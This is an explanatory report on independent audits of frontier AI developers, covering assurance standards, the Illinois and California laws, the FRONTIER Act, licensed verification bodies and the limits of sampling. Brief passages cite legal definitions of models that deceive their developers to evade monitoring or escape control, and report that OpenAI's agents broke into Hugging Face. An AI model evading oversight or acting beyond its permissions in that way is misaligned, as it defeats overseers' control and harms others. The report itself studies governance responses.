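# Independent audits of frontier AI developers: what they examine, how findings are rated and followed up, and what lawmakers are told

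## What an independent audit of an AI developer is

In an independent audit of an AI developer, an outside party compares what the company does with stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Frontier AI developers, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Much of what an outsider would need to judge the safety of these systems is in test logs and internal memos that few people outside the companies see. In 2026, several US states, members of Congress and the White House took up the idea of independent audits.

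The model for an independent audit of an AI developer is the yearly audit of company accounts. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a campaign group's article of October 2026, makes this comparison. Investors trust the figures a large company files because an accounting firm has staked its reputation on them, and Arthur Andersen collapsed because it had signed off on Enron's books. An AI audit would examine technical safeguards and legal compliance instead of money. The comparison works well for procedure but less well for criteria, since accountants have long-settled rules for a correct balance sheet and nobody has settled how to judge whether an AI developer is safe.

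### How an audit works

Accountants have described independent audits most carefully. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is the international standard for assurance work on anything other than past financial statements. It involves three parties. The company is responsible for what is being examined, the auditor examines it, and the intended users (regulators, customers, legislators) rely on the result. The audit is done for these users. Work that only helps the company improve is consulting, which the IAASB does not count as assurance.

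The auditor starts from criteria, the benchmarks for judging the subject. For an AI developer, these might come from a statute, an industry standard or the company's own published safety policy. The auditor then collects evidence, such as documents, system logs, interviews and test results. The IAASB asks for enough evidence ("sufficiency") of good enough quality ("appropriateness"). A hundred screenshots chosen by the company might be sufficient but not appropriate.

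When the evidence shows a gap between the criteria and what the company does, the auditor records a finding. US government auditors follow *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), usually called the Yellow Book, from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. GAO's *Additional GAGAS Requirements for Conducting Financial Audits* ("GAGAS" is short for generally accepted government auditing standards) requires auditors to develop the criteria, condition, cause and effect of a finding, as far as each matters to the audit. Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings*, a training text, adds a fifth element, a recommendation.

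An everyday case shows why the form has so many parts. Suppose an office rule requires two managers to sign every payment above $10,000, and an auditor finds that 6 of 40 such payments have only one signature. The rule is the criterion and the six payments are the condition. The cause might be that the second manager left in March and nobody took over the job. The effect is that one person could have sent the firm's money anywhere. Because the auditor has identified the cause, they can recommend appointing a new second signatory. An auditor who stopped at the condition would tell the staff to be more careful, which would not fill the vacancy.

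The auditor's conclusion answers the question the audit was meant to settle. A single finding does not necessarily make it unfavorable. The conclusion depends on whether the company's account of itself is wrong in a way that would matter to the people relying on it. The IAASB counts omissions, honest mistakes and deliberate falsehoods as misstatements. The auditor gives the conclusion and its basis in a written report. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence may qualify the conclusion. If that would not be enough for the report's users, the auditor must decline to give a conclusion or, where the law allows, withdraw. This rule could matter a good deal at AI companies, which control nearly all access to the evidence.

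### Testing a model, checking a claim, auditing a company

People use "audit" loosely for several kinds of outside scrutiny. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three activities that differ in what they can establish.

An *evaluation* measures or analyzes the properties of a model, a system or the organization that runs it. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. These evaluations are useful, but an outsider learns little from them about how the developer behaves when nobody is testing.

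A *verification* checks whether a specific claim is true. If a company states how much computing power it used to train a model, an outsider can compare the figure with the company's records. The model may still be dangerous even if the figure is accurate, because the verification covers only the claim about computing power.

An *audit* draws on both to examine the company systematically against criteria. The auditor might rerun a sample of the developer's safety tests, read its release checklists and interview staff to learn whether decisions follow the written policy. Brundage and colleagues held that frontier AI auditing in their full sense did not exist as of December 2025. But they counted one review among the first audits at the lowest of their four proposed AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much confidence they can give. In that review, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems,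 examined Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage.

An audit that uses evaluations as evidence also has their weaknesses. It is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure, according to *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group. Good auditing procedure does not fix a bad test, but it can require the auditor to state how far the conclusion depends on that test.

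### How much confidence a conclusion carries

Favorable audit conclusions about the same company can deserve very different amounts of trust. Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance. For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion, such as "the company complied with its safety policy in all material respects." For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk of being wrong, and gives a conclusion in negative form, reporting that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the company had materially failed to comply.

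The two sentences sound alike on a quick reading, but the second could be true either because the company complied or because the auditor did not look in the right place. The IAASB still requires limited assurance to raise users' confidence by an amount "clearly more than inconsequential." Neither level of assurance is a guarantee, though. Brundage and colleagues point to a persistent "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud but auditors promise less than that.

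The gap could be wider in AI. Brundage and colleagues call the lowest level of their scale limited assurance, and they estimate that an audit at that level takes a few weeks to a few months and typically covers one system. They say that audits at the two lower levels can catch a company's mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception, and that the two upper levels aim to catch deception but are not yet feasible. Readers could not learn an audit's length, scope or ability to detect deception from a headline reporting that a developer "passed an audit."

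Confidence also depends on whether the auditor is internal or external. An *internal audit* function is part of the company, and the IAASB describes its job as evaluating and improving the company's governance, risk management and internal controls. Internal auditors know where the records are and can examine them all year round, but they work for the organization they examine. An *external auditor* comes from outside the company and writes for people outside it, which helps credibility, though the auditor may still depend on the company for fees and access. The two complement each other, since an external auditor can build on the work of a competent internal team and learns something about the company if it has no such team.

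### What there is to examine besides the product

Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor has to examine the whole company, not just the released chatbots that anyone with an account can test, because serious harm can begin with a system that no customer uses. They count a general-purpose system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best.

Training is the obvious place for an audit to start. A developer has many models at once, including unfinished versions and ones built for particular customers, and it may not announce a large training run. Auditors can compare the runs it declares with records of how its computing hardware was used. If the declared runs do not account for that use, the company has either lost track of its own activities or left something out.

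Staff may work internally with research models and tools that have wider permissions than the public product, so an audit that finds no problems with the product can mislead readers who assume it describes the whole company.

A model's *weights* are the numbers it acquires in training, which determine how it behaves. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring. Strong security on the public service therefore offers little protection if the weights are stored insecurely. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have already lost intellectual property from their AI research to theft.

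Last, someone at the developer decides to release the model. A safety team can come under pressure to narrow its tests or sign off early to meet a launch date, and testing the finished model would not reveal that pressure. An auditor would need to find out who made the decision, what they had read, and whether anyone objected.

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, reflects the same concern. Its list of "critical safety incidents" covers unauthorized access to a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, as well as actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The first three could happen before a model is released.

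### How audits became a political question in 2026

In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised the state to "trust but verify" and noted that legislators in Illinois and New York were considering bills that included annual third-party audits. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to *United States*, a survey of the new rules by the lawyer Tam. Publishing the frameworks lets outsiders read what companies promise, but it doesn't show whether they keep those promises.

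On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary framework for examining frontier models before release. In response, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory third-party testing, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Illinois had just passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the consultancy ML Strategies describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier AI. Soon afterward Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares the draft with the state laws. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits of the largest developers, according to *What They're Saying*,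 from Trahan's office.

That summer OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. The Transparency Coalition says the news alerted the world to the need for safeguards. In September OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. At the end of that month six companies signed a voluntary pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

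By late October, the Transparency Coalition also listed new laws in California and Virginia. California's SB 813 starts work on standards for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government designates or licenses to assess AI risk. Its companion, AB 1405, bars unregistered auditors from the market. Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of how to license IVOs.

At a December 3 meeting with the White House, the accord's signatories agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

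| Measure | What outsiders would examine | Who would examine it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer's compliance, yearly from 2028 | Independent third party | Law |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI developers' safety and compliance, under standards still to come | IVOs and registered auditors | Law |
| Virginia HB 797 | Not yet settled | Licensed IVOs, if a later bill creates them | Law ordering a study |
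| FRONTIER Act | The largest frontier developers | Independent third parties | Bill in the US House |
| Executive Order 14409 | Frontier models before release | Federal agencies | Order in effect since June; companies take part voluntarily |
| White House accord | Model safety and internal controls | External auditor that the company hires | Voluntary pledge |

Illinois is the only jurisdiction in the table that firmly requires recurring outside audits, and Tam puts the first in 2028. The earliest deadline in the table comes from a voluntary pledge.

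### Where the views part

Even when people agree that outsiders should examine AI developers, most of the audit's design is still undecided, starting with the criteria. An auditor can check whether a company keeps its own promises, which are written down but may be weak. An outside standard could be stricter, but it might not last. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

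Who should conduct the audit is just as contested. Candidates include private firms, licensed bodies and government agencies, and in each case someone must decide who approves the auditors and who pays them. Rating the severity of findings is also difficult. An outdated document and an unguarded copy of a model's weights are both gaps, but a report that gave them equal space would be useless to a busy reader. Someone has to decide which gaps are serious, and whether harm to civil rights belongs on the same scale as catastrophe.

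Someone then has to act on the finding. Miranda Bogen, who directs CDT's AI Governance Lab, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). Whether the law should compel a company to fix what an auditor finds, and who confirms that the fix works, are still open questions.

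People disagree about how much of an audit's findings the public and legislators should see. *Question mark over AI giants' audits*, an opinion column in the Financial Express, proposes that evaluators control their technical conclusions, while companies may correct errors and flag details that would help an attacker. It suggests that an independent reviewer could decide what to withhold. The published version would still include the conclusion, the reasons for any redaction and any serious disagreement between the auditor and the company.

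## Auditing a developer against its own published commitments

An outside auditor can start by checking whether the developer did what it said it would do. This is called a *compliance audit*. The developer publishes a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and the law requires the developer to follow it.

Auditors can check a developer against its own commitments without an agreed standard for safety. This is useful because experts disagree about how safe an AI model has to be, and legislators could wait years for such a standard. If a developer writes that it will test every model before release, an auditor can check whether it did by using a list of its models with their test and release dates. Two competent auditors with the same records should reach the same answer, but they would be less likely to agree on whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

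The developer can't easily complain that the standard is uninformed or out of date, since its staff wrote it and can revise it as methods improve. A published promise also gives the state something to enforce. If a company falsely claims to have kept its promise, the state can punish the false statement without proving that a model hurt anyone.

Developers sometimes break these promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the public document that describes a model and its test results, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. Outsiders could spot this because model cards are public. Most promises concern events inside the company, such as who reviewed a test and when, and only someone with access to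 its records can check those.

### The Illinois law, step by step

Illinois has written this kind of audit into law. The state Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, with no House amendments (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, said the point was to have safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs," according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers.

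The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of "large frontier developers." These are companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A startup below the revenue threshold would not need an audit, even if it trained an equally large model.

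The Act also covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. An auditor auditing a framework under this law would have no reason to check whether the model discriminates against job applicants.

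The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later. A company that first qualifies as a large frontier developer after that has 90 days before its audit duty begins. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers might run a trial audit before the law requires one.

**What the framework must cover.** From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects:

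1. including national and international standards and industry best practices
2. setting thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
3. applying safeguards based on assessments against those thresholds
4. reviewing assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
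6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs new disclosures
7. securing unreleased model weights
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. governing the company so that staff carry out these processes
10. managing the risks of internal use, including models that get around oversight

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

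Each year the developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with the section of the Act that contains these duties. That section requires the developer to follow its own framework, so breaking a promise in the framework also violates the statute. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have access to technical experts in frontier model safety. Other provisions restrict financial ties between the auditor and the developer.

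The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may impose security protocols. It can require the auditor to read documents on its premises, restrict note-taking and copying, forbid the auditor to keep or remove materials, and demand confidentiality. These restrictions are sensible because thieves could target an auditor's files for details of how a company protects its model weights. But the Act does not say how to settle disputes over what is "reasonably necessary," and limits on note-taking can leave auditors comparing long records from memory, which is hard. Legislators apparently expected auditors to keep some notes, because they exempted any auditors' notes and work papers that reach the state from public-records requests.

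The auditor must state in the report whether the developer has "substantially complied." The report must also describe and explain any material deviations from the requirements, give the developer's rationale for them, and include any recommendations for improvement. It must list the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest and the procedures for managing those conflicts, and describe the audit's methodology and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. The lead auditor must sign it.

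The Act also calls for a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the developer has put senior people in charge and given them real power. An internal control is a routine or device that helps ensure a commitment is kept even when someone forgets or is in a hurry, such as a guard that must be closed before a machine will start. This part of the audit could be the most useful, because developers' own documents are weak in this area. Stelling and colleagues looked for an executive risk officer in 12 developers' frameworks, and only Anthropic's described such a post in detail.

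Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It may make the same redactions if the agency or the attorney general asks for access to the report. The developer must keep the full version for as long as it deploys the model and for five years after that.

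The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity, but private citizens cannot sue. Violations include skipping the audit, failing to publish a required document or report a critical safety incident, and breaking the developer's own framework. The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

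These are small sums for the companies involved. A $3 million penalty is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a smaller share for larger companies, so a developer may well worry more about the published report.

Congress could replace part of this arrangement, because Illinois will accept compliance with a federal regime that it designates as equivalent. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide to the Act by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that California and New York have similar provisions, but only Illinois requires the federal regime to include independent third-party audits.

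### What California wants in an audit report

California does not require AI developers to get an audit, according to the legal-news site Mondaq. AB 1405 instead regulates the auditors. Starting in January 2029, it bans unregistered auditors from conducting any "covered AI audit," which examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A September executive order directed the state to open the auditor registry earlier, in 2027.

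The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an entry in the news organization's database of bills, sets out what the auditor must give the company:

- the scope and objectives of the audit
- the results, with the documentation needed to show their basis
- for each deficiency, measures that would reasonably address it, if appropriate
- whether the company has implemented and followed its own internal safety standards, where these are within the audit's scope
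- the audit's limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access
- a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law

The item on limitations is an improvement on Illinois because it requires a California auditor to state what is missing. An Illinois auditor has to describe the methodology and the information reviewed, from which a careful reader might work out the gaps. Illinois is much stronger on publication, though, because the California report goes to the company and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

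The two laws could also conflict on record-keeping. California auditors must keep the documentation behind their results for at least ten years, but an Illinois developer may forbid its auditor to keep any materials. An auditor who wanted the same work to meet both states' requirements would have to negotiate with the developer beforehand for permission to keep the documentation.

### A hypothetical finding

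Suppose an auditor is checking a developer whose framework promises to finish a cyber-capability test on every model before anyone inside the company uses that model with tools. The test measures how well the model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Tools let a model act, for example by running code or sending commands to other machines. The order matters because a model with tools may no longer need a person to carry out an attack.

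For each model, the auditor gets the date the test finished from the safety team's records and the date staff first used the model with tools from the access logs. The hypothetical developer built 12 models that year. The test came first for nine of them, but staff began using the other three with tools too early, by 4, 9 and 21 days.

The promise is the criterion, and the three early uses are the condition. The effect is that for a total of 34 days, staff gave tools to models before anyone had finished measuring the models' hacking ability, which is worth recording even if nothing went wrong. The auditor can't tell the cause from the dates. Three teams may have ignored the rule, or the software that grants access to tools may never have checked whether a test existed. The auditor has to find out which before recommending anything.

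If this happened in Illinois, the auditor would have to report the early uses if they amounted to a material deviation, a term the Act does not define. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million if a court treated the early uses as a single first violation. If the court counted three violations, the maximum would be $7 million ($1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other two). The developer might face a further claim if it had publicly stated that it tested all 12 models on time. It could defend itself by showing that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, for instance because an internal dashboard had wrongly marked all the tests as complete.

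Even this simple promise can be read in more than one way. A test might "finish" when the last task runs or when someone reviews the results, and one engineer trying the model for ten minutes might or might not count as internal use. The auditor should settle these definitions before looking at the dates, or the company will be tempted to choose whichever reading clears it. California's existing frontier AI law also penalizes developers for violating their own frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues say it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation.

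### What a sample can miss

Auditors often examine a sample of the records to save time. Suppose the auditor of the hypothetical developer picks 4 of the 12 models at random. There are 495 ways to choose 4 models from 12. The auditor misses every early use if all four come from the nine models that the developer tested on time, and there are 126 ways to choose 4 from 9. The probability of missing all three is therefore

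126 / 495 ≈ 0.25.

The same answer comes from picking one model at a time: 9/12 × 8/11 × 7/10 × 6/9.

So an honest and competent auditor has about a 25% chance of finding nothing wrong at a company that broke its promise for a quarter of its models. Most likely, with a probability of about 51%, the sample contains exactly one of the three affected models, and the auditor would have to guess whether it was a single slip or part of a pattern. The sample has only a one-in-three chance of including the model that staff used 21 days early.

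A bigger sample quickly reduces the chance of missing all three. The chance falls to 9% with 6 models and below 2% with 8. With 10 it is zero, because only nine models have clean records. But an auditor with 12 models should check them all, since that means comparing only 24 dates.

Auditors can hardly avoid sampling when a promise covers thousands of events, such as every time a staff member gave a model access to tools. If staff broke the rule in 1% of those cases, a random sample of 20 would miss every violation about 82% of the time. The auditor would need a sample of about 300 to reduce that chance to 5%. Violations are likely to be rare at a fairly careful company, but with AI a single one might matter.

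Assessing internal controls can make up for some of this. An auditor who drew four clean models might still notice that nothing in the software stops an engineer from turning on tools before the test. But no sample would reveal a thirteenth model that the developer left off the list, so the auditor would still have to compare the list with the hardware records.

### Passing by promising little

The main objection to compliance audits is that a company can pass by promising little. Suppose the hypothetical developer rewrites its framework to say that it "may test models for cyber capability before internal use, as appropriate." The 12 models and all 24 dates stay the same, but the auditor no longer has a finding, and the company gets a clean report without having become any safer.

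Penalties strengthen a developer's incentive to promise less, because the attorney general can sue over every specific promise in its framework. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the company to make fewer of them. A developer that promises 12 tests and completes 9 on time would also look worse in its audit report than a rival that neither promises nor runs any.

Stelling and colleagues report that xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft framework but removed them from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. Whatever xAI's reasons for the change, an auditor working from the final version could not have checked Grok 4 against those thresholds.

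Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk organization, scored the frameworks of 12 companies to find out how much developers promise. They adapted established risk-management practice from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 weighted criteria for AI. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governing the company. For each criterion, a company could score from 0%, if its framework did not mention the matter, to 100%. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider." One researcher gave the initial scores for three of the groups and another scored governance, then two more reviewed all 780 scores.

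The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest (34%), followed by OpenAI (33%), the Emirati AI company G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Cohere scored lowest (8%). A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%.

| Group of criteria | Median score | Highest-scoring company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governing the company | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
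| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analyzing risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |

Scores on individual criteria matter more to auditors than the totals. Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to develop or release a model, which gives an auditor a good deal to check, such as who made a decision and on what basis. But every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it is willing to accept, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" that nobody can measure. An auditor could therefore confirm that the right committee met and approved a model, but have no stated limit to compare the risk with.

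Some developers already invite outsiders to check their compliance. In the version of its framework in the study, Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes." G42 committed to annual external audits of its compliance and scored 90% on that criterion, the highest of the 12.

These scores measure documents, so a careful company that writes little down could score below a careless one with a good writer. The researchers also credited companies for describing a process without judging its quality, so a developer could score points for a danger threshold it had set far too high. They acknowledge that scoring took judgment and that their benchmark was aspirational for a young industry. Other raters have reached different results. AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the frameworks, gave Meta 5%, while Stelling and colleagues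 gave it 21%.

There are two more reasons to treat the scores with caution. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. They also scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, so the leading score describes a document no longer in force. The criticism that the frameworks are vague still holds, because readers can check the quotations behind each score, and wording such as "as appropriate" is hard to audit no matter who does the scoring.

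### Setting a minimum by law

Supporters of compliance audits can reply that the law need not let a company alone decide what it promises. Legislators can set minimum contents for a framework and let the company add to them.

Illinois does some of this. Developers there must address both models that only their own staff use and the security of model weights, which are among the ten required subjects. They must also publish and justify material changes to their frameworks. This would address one of the complaints from Stelling and colleagues, who found that some developers had weakened commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders struggled to tell this from reasonable adaptation.

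But the Act mostly just names the ten subjects. It requires a framework that "describes how" the developer approaches each one, so a developer can comply by describing a weak approach. The hypothetical developer could meet the requirement on internal use with either its strict promise about cyber tests or its weaker rewrite. To close the gap, a law would need a specific requirement, such as "complete this test before internal use with tools." The federal FRONTIER Act would set its own minimum contents. In Europe, developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a framework that meets specified risk-management criteria.

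Lawmakers who want a stricter minimum could begin with what companies already promise. NVIDIA commits to regular safety drills, and OpenAI has a standing advisory group that reviews the evidence on a model's risks. When one company makes such a commitment, it is harder for others to call it impossible. Stelling and colleagues warn against reading too much into these commitments, because 16 of the 65 top scores came from companies outside the five they consider leaders in capability. Those companies may face less pressure to carry out what they write.

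Borrowing existing provisions works best for governance, where the best ones add up to 75%. For analyzing risks they reach only 39%, and legislators cannot copy a good method for measuring catastrophic risk if no company has published one. Legislators could still order every developer to state the maximum risk it will accept. A developer might then choose a very high maximum, and a compliance auditor would have to confirm that the developer had stated a maximum and stayed below it. To object to the maximum, the auditor would need the authority and expertise to judge how much risk is acceptable.

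## Licensing experts to judge whether the risk is acceptable

Under one proposal, the state would license independent verification organizations (IVOs) to judge whether an AI developer's risks are acceptable, and let them choose their own methods. An IVO could tell a developer that its safeguards are too weak even if the developer had kept every promise in its framework.

### Why license judges instead of writing tests

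If a law required every new model to attempt the same 50 hacking exercises, every model might solve all 50 within a year or two, and the test could no longer distinguish a fairly capable model from a dangerous one. Legislators would have to amend the law, and the new exercises might be out of date before the vote. An IVO could replace the exercises the same week it noticed the problem. The state would only have to check that the IVO's staff were competent, and a good security researcher's skills last much longer than any one test.

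Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the IVO model, argues that government can't keep pace with AI and that nobody should trust companies to assess themselves. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* proposes that government set standards for outcomes and that licensed expert bodies compete to verify whether AI systems meet them. Companies would opt in to earn public trust and clearer legal treatment. Elected governments would still decide what counts as safe enough, but they wouldn't have to design the tests.

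Fathom also sponsored California's IVO law, SB 813, so it is an advocate for IVOs. But philanthropists fund it and it accepts no corporate donations, which means AI companies aren't paying for its argument.

Writing rules too early can also entrench ineffective policies, while waiting can leave the public exposed. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call this an "evidence dilemma" in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A state that licenses experts can start work before anyone knows which tests are best.

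The hypothetical developer from the previous section could avoid a finding on its three late cyber tests by weakening its promise beforehand. An IVO could still judge the weaker promise inadequate. It could also object to the nine tests that finished on time if they were too easy to reveal a dangerous model.

### Size tiers in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the bill in the U.S. House, would use both compliance audits and IVOs. It would sort developers into tiers by size, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, which describes the bill as introduced in July. Companies in each tier would also have to meet the requirements of the tiers below.

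| Tier | Who is in it | What the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new model, and reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | A published framework, an annual independent compliance audit and federal registration |
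| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

The revenue and spending figures include affiliates and cover the previous 36 months. A company must exceed both thresholds, so a startup that had spent $8 billion on AI but earned only $40 million would not need a framework or an audit. The bill would let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the thresholds by rule, but the summary includes no power to lower them.

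For the two upper tiers, the bill would also require frameworks to meet minimum requirements. Each framework would have to cover thresholds for catastrophic risk, how the developer assesses that risk, the security of model weights, incident response, and decisions about release and internal use. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set the minimum requirements and write the rules for licensing IVOs. If the requirements only asked developers to describe their approach, they would leave the same gap as the Illinois law.

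### Testing the benchmark

IVOs would assess whether a very large developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." The bill's sponsors define this as mitigation "adequate to ensure a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk." IVOs would apply this standard to the developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards.

The most natural way to make this precise is to compare expected values. Let B be the anticipated benefits, p the probability of a catastrophe and L the loss if it happens. The mitigation is then acceptable if

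B > p × L.

Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $10 billion, which is less than the benefits, so the model passes. A law against catastrophic risk would then allow a 1-in-100 chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, which would surprise many people.

A second model with the same risk but only $5 billion in anticipated benefits would fail. Its developer could pass by cutting the probability of catastrophe to below 0.5% or by persuading the IVO that the benefits will exceed $10 billion. Producing a more optimistic forecast costs much less than making the model safer. The word "anticipated" makes it easier to rely on such a forecast, because the developer will usually know most about the model's likely uses and will have an incentive to be optimistic.

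The probability of catastrophe is even harder to settle. An IVO that puts it at 0.1% for the $20 billion model gets an expected loss of $1 billion and easily passes the model, while an IVO that puts it at 5% gets $50 billion and fails it. Both could be honest and competent, since there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate the rate. Stelling and colleagues found developers' frameworks weak on this kind of risk analysis.

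In this comparison, all of a model's benefits seem to count, but only catastrophic harms do, with about the same thresholds for casualties and damage as in Illinois. A model that helped thousands of fraudsters steal small sums could pass without the IVO weighing those losses, unless it chose to subtract them from the benefits. The people who receive the benefits may also not be the people who bear the risk, so a profitable model could pass by enriching its customers while endangering everyone else.

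The benchmark also would not require a developer that has passed to add a cheap safeguard. In the $20 billion example, a $50 million safeguard that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion, but the developer could decline to buy it. A stricter law could require every safeguard that costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent.

Still, no useful model has zero risk, and someone would also have to choose the number for any fixed limit. Governments approve drugs with dangerous side effects when the drugs do enough good. *SB 813* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, records that Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a similar comparison in June, likening AI to cars, airplanes and drugs. But he wanted the authorities to block models that don't meet "high standards of safety," which sounds stricter than weighing benefits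 against risk.

An IVO could make the benchmark stricter by requiring a model to pass even at the high end of the plausible range for p. The summary doesn't require this, so two developers with equally dangerous models could get different verdicts because their IVOs handle uncertainty differently.

### Emergency orders

An IVO that determines a model poses an *imminent catastrophic risk*, meaning one that is present or impending, would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. IVOs could see unredacted records at any time, so they might notice such a risk before any government agency.

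The Secretary could issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent. A final order would need a written finding and last up to 90 days, with a fresh finding required for each renewal. Every order would have to state what the developer must do to get it lifted. The developer could demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day per violation, and willful violations would be crimes.

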